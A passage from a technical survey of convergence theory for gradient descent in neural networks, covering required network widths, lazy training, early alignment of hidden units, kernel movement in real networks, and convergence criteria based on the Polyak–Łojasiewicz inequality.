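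Barboni and colleagues extend their analysis to continuous token distributions, such as uniform distributions on cubes. They prove that no non-zero combination of errors gives a zero gradient for V, and treat this as equivalent to a positive smallest eigenvalue. The equivalence fails with infinitely many tokens, because opposite errors on two nearly identical tokens almost cancel in the gradient. Since the tokens can be arbitrarily close, the smallest eigenvalue is zero. The local convergence theorem therefore applies only to finite sets of tokens.

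The model has only attention layers, and every token can attend to all the others. Language models that generate text normally use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Barboni and colleagues leave that case open because it breaks symmetries their proof uses. They also keep the dimension of each head fixed as the number of heads grows, whereas practical transformers usually increase the token dimension along with the number of heads.

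## How wide the network must be

The reference theorem requires a width of order n⁴/λ0⁴, which its proof uses to keep kernel drift below λ0/4. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, n⁴ alone is about 6 × 10¹⁸. With extra conditions on the data, the labels or the initial weights, later proofs lowered the requirement to about √n for some deep networks, which is close to the smallest width that could work.

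### The counting floor

A network's P weights determine its n outputs, one for each training example. If P is smaller than n, the possible outputs fill zero volume in the n-dimensional space of labels, so almost every list of labels is impossible to fit exactly. Fitting arbitrary labels therefore takes at least n weights. Zhang and colleagues constructed a network that does it with 2n + d weights, so about twice this minimum can be enough.

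This argument concerns exact fits. On suitable inputs, a single sine unit can come arbitrarily close to any labels between −1 and 1, but only with very large weights.

With one hidden layer and both layers trained, the network has m(d + 1) weights, so m must be at least n/(d + 1). For CIFAR10, this means at least 17 units. In a deep network, two neighbouring hidden layers of width m have m² weights between them, so a width of order √n can be enough.

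Networks used in practice are not far above this minimum. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, point out that about a million weights are enough to fit random labels on CIFAR10, and 24 million are enough for 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. That is about 20 weights per label in both cases.

Gradient descent may not find good weights even when they exist. Soudry and Carmon showed in 2016 that if md ≥ n, the training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable. But Du and colleagues noted in 2018 that the loss of a ReLU network has kinks, and that it is hard to show that gradient descent reaches a differentiable minimum.

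### Measuring all the weights together

The first large reduction in the required width came from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*. They trained only the hidden weights of a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. They bounded the length of the whole weight vector's path, whereas the reference proof's bound allows every unit to move as far as the fastest one could.

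For gradient flow, the argument is short. The weight vector moves at speed √(u·K(t)u), and the length of the residual falls at the rate u·K(t)u/|u|. Dividing the first by the second gives the distance travelled per unit of error removed, which is at most 1/√λ_min. If the smallest eigenvalue stays at or above λ0/2, the total distance is therefore at most

D = |u(0)|·√(2/λ0).

For the earlier example with 16 inputs, labels of ±1 and λ0 = 0.05, this is 25, compared with 640 from the unit-by-unit bound.

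The other saving comes from following the matrix of gradients instead of the entries of the kernel matrix. Let G be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of f(x_i), so that K(t) = GGᵀ. Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products x_i·x_j. When the weights move a distance D, the change in G stretches no vector by more than β√(Λ/m)·D, where β again bounds the activation's curvature. The smallest singular value of G starts at or above √(3λ0/4) and has to stay above √(λ0/2), which requires

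m > 79 β²Λ|u(0)|²/λ0².

Since Λ is at most n and |u(0)|² is of order n, a width of order n²/λ0² controls the drift for any inputs. In the 16-input example with β = 1, this bound is about 8 million units in the worst case, Λ = 16, compared with 2.7 × 10¹² under the earlier bound. The initial kernel matrix now determines the required width, which is about 71 million units by Hoeffding's inequality, with paired units and a failure probability of 1%.

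If the inputs point in many different directions, Λ is only about n/d, and the drift condition becomes md ≥ Cn²/λ0². Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that for softplus and inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, with d ≤ n ≤ cd², a width of order

n²/d

is enough. Gradient descent then reduces the error to a fraction ε in about (n/d)·log(1/ε) steps. For numbers the size of CIFAR10's, n²/d is about 800,000, before constants.

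The main theorem states the width condition in terms of the inputs alone, which requires the average of zσ′(z) over a standard normal z to be non-zero. This holds for softplus, but the average is zero for tanh and sine because their derivatives are even functions, so they require a more general version of the theorem that uses λ0. For ReLU, the same approach gives a width of n⁴/d³, which is larger than n²/d by a factor of (n/d)².

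### Relying on one wide layer

If the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and only the output weights change, training is an ordinary least-squares problem. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that in this case a width of n, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the data, is enough for a perfect fit. The relevant kernel matrix contains the inner products of the hidden layer's outputs. Its rank is at most the width m, so any proof that relies on this matrix alone needs m to be at least n.

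Several proofs apply when all the layers are trained but guarantee progress through the inner products of a single wide layer's outputs. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020) uses the first hidden layer and shows that only this layer needs a width of n. The other layers can have constant widths as long as they narrow towards the output. The method does not cover ReLU, because it needs an activation whose slope is Lipschitz and never reaches zero.

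*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) removed this restriction for deep ReLU networks by using the output weights' matrix, which depends on the last hidden layer's values, not its slopes. Because ReLU is Lipschitz, those values change by a limited amount when the weights move, so the proof doesn't require counting the units that switch on or off.

The width in Nguyen's theorem depends heavily on the initial weights:

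- A width of n in the last hidden layer is enough if the output weights start at zero and all the hidden weights are sufficiently large.
- With one hidden layer and LeCun's initialisation, a common Gaussian scheme that scales each layer's variance to its number of inputs, the requirement is n².
- For deeper networks, the last hidden layer needs a width of n³ times the cube of d or of the other layers' width, whichever is larger. The output weights must also start smaller than LeCun's scheme prescribes.

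The first initialisation works because the hidden-layer outputs are very large, so tiny output weights can fit the labels. These small weights produce small gradients for the hidden weights, so the hidden layers hardly change relative to their size. Although gradient descent updates every layer, training is close to solving the least-squares problem with fixed hidden layers.

Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, trained both layers of a smooth network with one hidden layer. They brought the total number of weights down to n^(3/2), up to logarithms, which means a width of

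n^(3/2)/d.

Their estimate applies when n grows at least as fast as d², so d is at most about √n and the width is at least n, as the rank argument requires.

This bound has unusual conditions. Song and colleagues assume that the output weights stay bounded throughout training, and suggest that a projection after each step could enforce this. They also assume that the vector of labels has length at most 1, whereas n labels of ±1 form a vector of length √n. With such labels, the same calculation raises the width to about n^(3/2)/√d. The activation must be zero at zero and must not be odd. GELU meets both requirements, but softplus is not zero at zero and tanh is odd. Song and colleagues suspect that the requirement at zero is only a convenience.

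### Near the floor in deep networks

A proof for widths below n needs more than the outputs of one layer. Bombari and colleagues used the weights between the last two hidden layers. If both layers have width m, they are connected by m² weights, so the kernel matrix for those weights can have rank n when m is only about √n.

They proved that its smallest eigenvalue is of order m² with high probability, for ordinary Gaussian initial weights and a smooth, non-linear activation. The number of weights between the two layers has to exceed n by a logarithmic factor, and no layer may be wider than a constant times the one before it. The inputs must be drawn independently from a distribution under which every Lipschitz function of the input stays close to its mean. Gaussian inputs and uniform points on a sphere or cube meet this condition, as do images from a generator network with a suitable Lipschitz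 constant.

A positive eigenvalue at the start does not prove convergence, because the kernel matrix of such a narrow network could change a great deal during training. Bombari and colleagues therefore altered the initial weights by pairing the units of the last hidden layer so that the initial output is zero, and multiplying the variance of the output weights by d³n². Larger output weights make the outputs more sensitive to the hidden weights, so the hidden weights can move much less and still fit the labels. Gradient descent then converges linearly, in about n·log(1/ε) steps if all the widths are comparable to d.

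For a data set the size of CIFAR10 (n = 50,000), the output weights would start about 8.5 billion times larger than usual. The number of weights between the two layers must also grow faster than n·log⁸ n. At n = 50,000, log⁸ n is about 190 million, and the square root of n·log⁸ n is about 3 million. The result therefore comes near the counting floor in its power of n, but it doesn't guarantee convergence at a width near √n for data sets of ordinary size.

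The table compares the squared-loss results, omitting constants and logarithms. Each width applies only under the conditions in its row.

| Result | Activation | Data | Initial weights | Layers trained | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference theorem, one hidden layer | Smooth, analytic | No two inputs parallel | Gaussian | Both | n⁴/λ0⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Softplus | Uniform on the sphere, d ≤ n ≤ cd² | Gaussian hidden weights; fixed output weights of both signs | Hidden | n²/d |
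| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | Same | Same | Hidden | n⁴/d³ |
| Song and colleagues | Smooth, zero at zero, not odd | Spread-out inputs, d at most √n; label vector of length at most 1 | Gaussian, with a limit on the product of the two scales | Both; output weights assumed bounded | n^(3/2)/d |
| Nguyen, one hidden layer | ReLU | Independent random inputs | Gaussian (LeCun) | Both | n² |
| Nguyen, any depth | ReLU | Last hidden layer's outputs linearly independent at the start | Zero output weights, very large hidden weights | All | n, last hidden layer |
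| Bombari and colleagues, deep | Smooth | Independent random inputs, concentrated | Gaussian, paired, with greatly enlarged output weights | All | √n |

Even within the table, comparing powers of n can be misleading because the results make different assumptions about the inputs. The reference theorem covers any fixed list of non-parallel inputs, and its λ0 may be tiny. Most of the later results assume random or spread-out inputs, for which the corresponding eigenvalue is at least a constant and so drops out of the formula.

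### Widths that do not grow with a power of n

For classification with logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that a width polylogarithmic in n can be enough for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* gives their width as 1/γ⁸, up to logarithms, and proves H¹⁶/γ⁸ for deep ReLU networks. The margin γ is roughly the largest number for which some weight change of length one raises y_i f(x_i) by at least γ on every example, in the linear approximation at initialisation.

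The margin stays constant as n grows only if the labels fit the kernel well, and for random labels it typically shrinks. If the weight change raises y_i f(x_i) by at least γ on every example, it does so on average, so γ cannot exceed the length of the average of the vectors y_i∇f(x_i). For random labels of ±1, the expected squared length of that average is the sum of the diagonal entries of K divided by n². The diagonal entries of the ReLU kernel are ½, so this is 1/(2n). The margin is then typically at most about 1/√(2n), and 1/γ⁸ is at least about 16n⁴. For arbitrary labels, the width bound therefore again contains a high power of n.

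The conclusion is also weaker, because the training error after T steps is of order 1/(γ²T) and does not fall geometrically. Correct classification requires only that each output have the right sign, not that the network match n exact values, as it must to fit the data under squared loss. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem therefore explains why a network of modest width can learn labels clearly related to the inputs, but not why gradient descent fits random labels.

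Aich and colleagues start from a framework that needs a width of only order H³, whatever the number of examples n. However, they assume that the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue is positive at the start, that the matrix changes slowly near the initial weights, and that training stays in that region. The first assumption makes the required width depend on n, because the kernel matrix always has a zero eigenvalue when the network has fewer than n weights.

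### Sufficient and necessary widths

All the bounds above give sufficient widths. If a network is narrower, the proof no longer applies, but training may still succeed. Zhu's formal theorem shows how far a sufficient width can exceed the width training needs. For tanh, its drift condition requires about 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons with 16 inputs in eight dimensions, and 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ with 32 inputs in 16 dimensions.

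At four bytes per weight, the network for 16 inputs would take up 90 to 190 petabytes. The lower bound from the counting argument is two units in both cases.

Most of this gap comes from the method of proof. With fixed output weights and λ0 = 0.05, the argument based on the whole weight vector needed tens of millions of units for 16 inputs. That is still far above the floor, but more than ten million times smaller than Zhu's figure.

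Du and colleagues' 2018 experiments used much narrower networks than their theorem required. For their 1,000 random inputs of dimension 1,000, λ0 is about ¼, so their bound of n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) exceeds 10²⁰ units. Yet the wider networks trained faster and their weights moved less, as the proof describes for far greater widths.

These experiments support the mechanism but do not identify the smallest width that works. When random inputs have as many dimensions as there are examples, they are linearly independent, so even a linear function can fit any labels.

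Oymak and Soltanolkotabi tested experimentally how wide the network must be. They gave n = 100 random inputs random labels, varied the width m and the input dimension d up to 25, and trained ten networks for each combination. They counted a run as successful if the relative error fell below 0.25% within 15,000 steps. For both softplus and ReLU, training changed from almost certain failure to almost certain success close to the curve md = n, where the number of hidden weights equals the number of labels. With 200 inputs, the change was even closer to the curve. For 100 inputs in 20 dimensions, the boundary is at about five hidden units, whereas n²/d is 500 and n⁴ is 100 million.

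Bombari and colleagues found a similar transition in deeper ReLU networks, which they trained from ordinary Gaussian initial weights with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. The final loss dropped from 1 to 0 once the widths reached the order of √n, even without the greatly enlarged output weights in their theorem.

Both experiments used random inputs. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi caution that the boundary may be different for the worst data sets. For some of these, no width is enough, as the hexagon example showed for softplus networks without biases.

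## Initial scale, and whether real networks stay near their start

When a wide network's output is scaled by 1/√m, where m is the width, its weights move so little while fitting the labels that the network behaves like its linear approximation at initialisation. Researchers call this lazy training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) traced it to the scale of the output, which can be large at any width. If the output starts at zero, multiplying it by a large enough constant makes almost any smooth model lazy.

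### Output scale at a fixed width

In the model αh(w), α is a constant and h is a smooth function that equals zero at the initial weights. A given movement of the weights changes the output in proportion to α, so fitting the labels takes a movement of order 1/α. Because α multiplies both the gradients and the curvature, the fractional change in the gradients per unit of distance does not depend on α. The gradients therefore change by a fraction of order 1/α while the model fits the labels.

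Chizat and colleagues turned this into a test by comparing two relative changes over one small step, the fall in the loss and the change in the gradients. For squared loss, the gradients change much less than the loss when

κ = |u(0)| C/G²

is far below 1. Here G is the largest factor by which the first derivatives of the outputs stretch a change in the weights, and C is the corresponding factor for the second derivatives. Both are proportional to α, so κ falls like 1/α. The output has to start near zero, since otherwise |u(0)| would also grow with α and cancel the gain. Pairing the hidden units achieves this, as does subtracting the initial output from the model.

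A model with four weights shows the effect. Its output is α(ab − cd), all four weights start at 1, and the only training example has input 1 and label 1. Under gradient flow, a and b grow by a common factor while c and d shrink by the same factor. The kernel matrix is the single number α²(a² + b² + c² + d²), which starts at 4α².

| α | Final a and b | Final c and d | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
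| 10 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 3.18 | 0.31 | 410% |

All three versions reach zero loss, because the kernel never falls below its initial value. Only the first is lazy.

Chizat and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for general smooth models. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix of h, and let C now be the Lipschitz constant of its derivative. They divide the squared loss by α² to keep the training speed comparable. If h starts at zero and

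α > 32 |y| G C/λ^(3/2),

then gradient flow satisfies |u(t)| ≤ e^(−λt/4) |u(0)|. The theorem has no width condition, but λ can be positive only if the model has at least n weights. For models with fewer weights, they proved that gradient flow at large α usually still converges linearly, but to a local minimum whose loss is generally positive.

Larger initial weights can have the same effect as a larger α. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. Chizat and colleagues tested this by training a network of 50 units on 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, with labels generated by a network with three hidden units. The loss on new data rose with the initial scale, then levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. In a two-dimensional version with 15 inputs, small and large initial weights both gave almost zero training loss, but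 the units turned towards the three directions that generated the labels only when the initial weights were small.

### Why 1/m scaling lets features change

The reference network's output is the average over its m hidden units multiplied by √m, so its scale grows with the width and κ falls like 1/√m. If the sum over the units is instead multiplied by 1/m, the output is a plain average and κ no longer tends to zero.

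If a network's output is the average of its m hidden units' contributions (1/m scaling), changing the output by 1 requires the contributions to change by about 1 on average, however large m is. If their sum is multiplied by 1/√m instead, a coordinated change of about 1/√m in each contribution is enough. Hidden units can therefore change what they respond to under 1/m scaling, while under 1/√m scaling they keep almost the same random responses throughout training.

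The convergence proof fails under 1/m scaling. The kernel matrix is then m times smaller, so a fair comparison requires a step size m times larger. With this step size, the bound on each unit's movement becomes 2L√n |u(0)|/λ0, where L again bounds the slope of the activation. The bound no longer contains the factor 1/√m, so extra width no longer makes the movement small, and proofs for this setting need a different method.

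In experiments with 100-dimensional inputs, Chizat and colleagues increased the width m under both scalings. The test error grew with m under the 1/√m scaling and stayed fairly close to zero under 1/m.

### Small initial weights and early alignment

Leaving the lazy regime can also make training fail. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies ReLU networks f(x) = Σ a_r σ(w_r·x) whose initial weights in both layers have size s/√m, where s is small and fixed. The initial output is at most of order s² at any width. Apart from training speed, the reference scaling corresponds to s = m^(1/4), which grows with the width.

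While the outputs are close to zero, the residual stays close to −y. The direction of each hidden unit's weight vector then changes at a rate that does not depend on s, but the vector's length must grow from near zero, which takes a time of order log(1/s). The directions therefore settle before the network has fitted any of the data, and most units point in a few shared directions. Boursier and Flammarion call this early alignment.

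Their example of failure has three data points arranged in a shallow V. One instance has inputs (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1), where the second coordinate acts as a bias, and labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU units fit these labels exactly:

f = max(0, 1.056z + 0.05) + max(0, −1.056z + 0.05), where z is the first coordinate.

With small initial weights, however, every unit with a positive output weight turns towards Σ y_k x_k, which points along (0, 1), except those inactive on all three inputs, which never move. The aligned units are active on all three inputs, so together they compute a linear function of them. Training then converges to the best linear fit, which is 0.7 at every point and has a loss of 0.27.

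A new unit with a positive output weight, active on only one of the outer points, would lower the loss, but early alignment has left no such unit. Units with negative output weights would, in every direction, raise the loss or leave it unchanged to first order.

The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix also explains the failure. It is positive at the start because no two inputs are parallel and the network has many units with Gaussian directions. Once all active units are linear on the data, the gradients of the three outputs depend linearly on two-dimensional inputs, so the matrix has rank at most two. The final residual, (−0.3, 0.6, −0.3), is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

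Boursier and Flammarion proved that this happens at every width, including the infinite-width limit, once s is below a threshold that depends only on the data. The result still holds if the inputs and labels change slightly. The proof requires ReLU and initial output weights at least as large as the hidden weight vectors, |a_r| ≥ |w_r|, which prevents the output weights from changing sign. Without this condition, training on the same three points reaches zero loss, but in another of their experiments it still failed. For leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, the threshold on s depends on the width. With a smooth activation, an infinitely wide network that starts with units in every direction keeps them throughout training, so training cannot fail through this mechanism.

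A network can still fit its data well after its units align. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) describes a ReLU network with 50 hidden units trained on a two-dimensional toy data set. Its active units gathered around two directions, and then the loss dropped sharply twice, to near zero.

In a follow-up, *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) found that failing to fit the training labels can be an advantage. They studied labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise. They proved that, with a small initial scale and restrictive conditions on the inputs, a ReLU network of any width converges to a nearly linear function close to the least-squares fit once the number of training examples n exceeds order d³ log d, where d is the input dimension. This function does not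 fit the noise, so the training loss stays positive.

They also trained a network of 10,000 units on five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, without imposing those conditions. The network fitted 500 noisy labels exactly. With more than about 3,000 examples it no longer did, despite having 60,000 weights, and its loss on new data fell close to the noise level. Experiments with the smooth activation GELU, or with the Adam optimiser, gave similar results. So in practice, a smooth activation does not guarantee zero training loss when the initial scale is small.

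### Linearised image classifiers

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR10 with squared loss and values of α from 1 to 10⁷. They subtracted the initial output so that every run started from zero. As α increased, test accuracy dropped and then levelled off, while more ReLU units kept their initial on-off pattern.

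They then made the networks wider, with eight times as many channels for VGG-11 and seven times as many for a residual network (ResNet). They trained each one normally and at α = 10⁷ with cross-entropy loss. At α = 10⁷, the on-off patterns did not change.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
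| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Two methods with fixed, unlearned image features reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the test images, well above the linearised networks.

The training accuracies matter more for the convergence theorem. The linearised networks had far more weights than training images but misclassified about 40% of those images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues are tiny compared with the largest, so the corresponding errors barely shrink in any practical training time. The standard networks fitted almost every image, so their success must depend on something other than the initial kernel matrix.

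### How the kernel matrix moves during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the kernel matrix of a small residual network, ResNet20, through 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus their cosine similarity, so rescaling the whole matrix does not count as movement. The matrix changed quickly during the first two or three epochs. It then kept moving at a slower, steady rate, even when the step size was constant.

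To find out what the movement contributed, they trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched the full training run.

Large steps explain only part of the early gap. Fort and colleagues repeated the second stage with the original nonlinear network and very small steps. When this stage began in the first few epochs, the nonlinear network still reached a lower error than the linear one. When it began later, the two behaved much alike. The kernel description therefore fits the later part of training well, but with a kernel that the network has already learned from the data.

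More recent studies find similar changes. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares training examples by the cosine similarity of their gradients. As a classifier trained, the 100 nearest neighbours of an example under this measure increasingly shared its label. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports that training brought related materials with very different compositions closer together and concentrated the kernel in a few leading directions. We can't tell from either finding how small the kernel's smallest eigenvalue became, and the convergence argument depends on that eigenvalue.

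St-Arnaud and colleagues question whether lazy networks have fixed features. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a subset of text8, a collection of English text, and measured how much the last hidden layer's output changed. When the width increased from 10,000 to 30,000, the length of this change rose from 4.9 to 10.6, and the largest change in a single unit rose from 0.096 to 0.138. They argue that many small changes can add up to a substantial one, and prove that the inner product of the layer's outputs on two inputs changes during training even at infinite width.

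This inner product is a sum over m units and grows in proportion to m. By the formula St-Arnaud and colleagues use for the movement of each unit, its change stays bounded. The kernel matrix contains the inner product divided by m, so the effect of this change vanishes as the width grows, which is compatible with a constant kernel. Their measurements are harder to interpret. Under lazy training, the change in a single unit should shrink as the width grows, but the measured change increased. They do not compare the total change with the length of the layer's output, which would show whether the total change was large.

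### Step sizes beyond the proof's limit

The theorem permits steps of order λ0/n² for a loss summed over the examples. Practitioners usually average the loss, which raises the limit to order λ0/n, or at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 50,000 images if λ0 is below 1. Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11 with a far larger initial step size of 1, although the comparison is rough because VGG-11 and the theorem's network scale their weights differently.

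With a fixed kernel matrix, gradient descent is stable for step sizes up to 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In real training, the kernel K(t) changes, and so does this limit. Close to zero loss, the largest curvature of the squared loss is approximately the largest eigenvalue of K(t), because the rest of the Hessian is proportional to the residuals. If that eigenvalue grows, a step size that was stable at the start can become unstable later. In the four-weight model with α = 0.1, the kernel grows from 0.04 to 0.204, so the limit falls from 50 to 9.8.

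With full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. The loss goes up on some steps but still falls over longer periods. Researchers call this the edge of stability. The theorem cannot describe this behaviour because the loss falls at every step in its proof.

*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that training at the edge of stability aligns the kernel matrix more closely with the labels. Its theory covers two-layer linear networks, with a partial extension to two-layer ReLU networks. Large steps may therefore contribute to feature learning. Fort and colleagues cite a related result that infinitely wide networks leave the linear regime and outperform the fixed kernel when the step size exceeds a critical value set by the initial curvature.

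Large steps can also rule out some solutions. Qiao and colleagues argued in 2024 that, with one-dimensional inputs and many noisy examples, gradient descent with ordinary step sizes cannot converge to a function that fits every label, because such solutions are unstable. Boursier and Flammarion found that their networks failed to fit the labels even with arbitrarily small steps, so early alignment and instability appear to be separate obstacles.

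### The feature-learning objection and replies

Critics of the lazy account object that it leaves out feature learning, in which hidden units come to represent useful properties of the data. Chizat and colleagues concluded from their experiments that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult high-dimensional tasks. Yang and Hu found in 2021, as St-Arnaud and colleagues summarise, that a network trained to represent words in the infinite-width lazy limit scored close to zero on word analogies, because its word vectors stayed random. A network scaled so that its features could change scored much higher.

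The objection concerns accuracy on new data, so it does not contradict the theorem, which is about training error. But the theorem does not show that ordinary networks fit their training data for the same reason. Zhu says his machine-checked version of the theorem has narrow practical scope.

St-Arnaud and colleagues defend the kernel as a baseline. They cite a 2020 comparison by Lee and colleagues in which infinite-width kernels often outperformed finite networks, although ordinary convolutional networks usually beat the kernels. They also think it is too simple to divide training into lazy and feature-learning regimes. Measurements by Fort and colleagues support a limited version of this view, since a linear approximation works well once the kernel has changed.

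Fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model on a new task, is a more promising setting for the theory. The starting weights already encode useful features, so they may need to move only a little. The reference theorem does not apply because these weights are not Gaussian, but Chizat and colleagues' theorem for large α allows any starting point where the smallest eigenvalue is positive.

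Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, measured how far the weights of the language model LLaMA 3-8B moved during fine-tuning. The mean drift stayed below 0.011 in every group of weights. They used a kernel analysis to predict which positions in a text the training signal needs to pass through. For models that process text from left to right, the analysis points to the last positions. In nearly all their language, image and video tests, training through a small subset of positions matched or beat training through all of them.

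This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because small weight changes alone do not keep the kernel constant. Much of the analysis also uses a simpler kernel built from the model's hidden states, which corresponds to training only a linear output layer. Kowsher and Chen present it as a guide to design and do not claim that it describes fine-tuning exactly.

Their measurements also suggest that fitting arbitrary labels this way would be slow. For single positions in three language models, the sum of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues was 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest one. With 1,000 examples, the average eigenvalue, and therefore also the smallest, is at most about 0.5% of the largest. Fine-tuning through one position can therefore be fast only if the required change in the outputs lies mainly along the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

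*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the kernel nearly constant by adding a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. The linear theory therefore applies by design, and the result does not show that fine-tuning without the penalty is lazy.

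## Convergence proofs that let the weights move far

Proofs for wide networks show that the kernel matrix stays nearly constant, so its smallest eigenvalue stays positive. Linear convergence requires only that this eigenvalue stay positive, and other proofs establish this in different ways. Some proofs don't require a positive eigenvalue but reach a weaker conclusion. Several of these alternatives still confine the weights to a ball around their starting point, but they do so without making every layer wide.

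### A condition on the starting point

Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, a paper first posted in 2022, gives a criterion for any non-negative loss L with continuous second derivatives. Suppose the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds with constant μ in a ball of radius r around the initial weights. If

2L(0) < μr²,

then gradient flow stays in the ball and converges to a point with zero loss, and L(t) ≤ e^(−2μt) L(0). Gradient descent also converges linearly if the step size is small enough. The criterion does not assume that a zero-loss point exists, because the proof shows that the ball contains one.

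The proof bounds the length of the weights' path, much as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi did for squared loss. The inequality implies that the weights travel at most √(2/μ) per unit decrease in √L, so the path is at most √(2L(0)/μ) long. The criterion makes this bound smaller than r, so the weights never reach the edge of the ball.

For squared loss, the path length is at most |u(0)|/√μ. Liu and colleagues' earlier result required the inequality to hold in a ball of radius 2B|u(0)|/μ, where B is the Lipschitz constant of the outputs. Since μ is at most B², Chatterjee's ball has at most half that radius.

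An and Lu, in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Local Łojasiewicz Condition*, extended the approach to stochastic gradient descent. Their proof needs a further assumption about the local shape of the loss, and it guarantees convergence only with positive probability because sampling noise can push the weights out of the ball.

### How positive weights satisfy the condition

Chatterjee applied the criterion to fully connected networks of any fixed width and depth. The inputs must be linearly independent, so n can be at most d. The activations must be twice continuously differentiable, strictly increasing and equal to 0 at 0. Softplus minus log 2 qualifies, but GELU and SiLU do not, because they decrease for some negative inputs.

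The initialisation sets all biases and first-layer weights to zero, makes every weight between hidden layers positive, and makes the output weights positive and large. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight from input coordinate s to unit r of the first hidden layer is x_s q_r(x), where q_r(x) sums the contributions of all paths from that unit to the output. Each contribution is a product of weights and activation slopes. The initialisation makes all these contributions positive, so they cannot cancel as they could with mixed signs.

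The first layer's part of the kernel matrix has entries (x_i·x_j) Σ_r q_r(x_i) q_r(x_j). Its smallest eigenvalue is at least

λ_in · Σ_r min_i q_r(x_i)²,

where λ_in is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products x_i·x_j. Linear independence makes λ_in positive. Chatterjee chose r as half the smallest weight between hidden layers, so these weights stay positive throughout the ball and the bound holds there too.

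Because the first layer starts at zero, the initial output is zero however large the output weights are. The initial loss therefore depends only on the labels, while μ grows roughly with the square of the output weights, so the criterion holds when the output weights are large enough.

For example, for a network with a single tanh unit and two unit-length inputs 60 degrees apart with labels 1 and 0, Chatterjee's formula gives a sufficient output weight of about 15. The criterion allows the weights to move by up to 0.5, but they need to move only about 0.07 to fit the labels, and the slope of the activation changes by less than 0.5%. This is lazy training with one hidden unit, and Chatterjee describes the proof as in the spirit of lazy-training results.

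The theorem shows that neither large width nor randomness is essential when the inputs are linearly independent. The activation's slope and curvature also need not be bounded over the whole real line, because the proof uses the activation only on a bounded interval. The theorem covers even the linear activation σ(z) = z, since the inputs alone make λ_in positive. But requiring linearly independent inputs is a severe restriction, allowing at most 3,072 of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images.

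Chatterjee also showed that gradient descent converges from Gaussian initial weights if every weight after the first layer falls between 2M and 3M, for some M of at least 1, and the first-layer weights are small enough. This event has positive probability, but for two hidden layers of five units each and LeCun's initialisation, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

In experiments with networks of this size, the loss fell geometrically over several orders of magnitude from the positive start, whereas runs from ordinary Gaussian weights did not consistently reach zero loss. The output weights in the positive start were 1, but the theorem requires them to exceed 1.25 for the hidden weights used, so the positive start can help even when the guarantee does not apply.

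### One wide layer

In *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, Nguyen and Mondelli proved linear convergence to zero loss when n > d for networks with a wide first hidden layer followed by narrowing ones.

The proof uses the gradient with respect to the second weight matrix. This gradient is the product of two matrices, one containing the first hidden layer's outputs on the n examples and the other containing the errors passed back from the network's output. If the first layer has at least n units, its outputs can be linearly independent across the examples. When they are, errors on different examples cannot cancel in the gradient.

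Because the layers narrow, non-zero errors also stay non-zero in the backward pass. Each step back multiplies the error by the transpose of a weight matrix, which maps a narrower layer to a wider one. If the matrix has full rank, this multiplication cannot turn a non-zero error into zero. The activation slopes multiply the error too, so they must stay above a positive constant.

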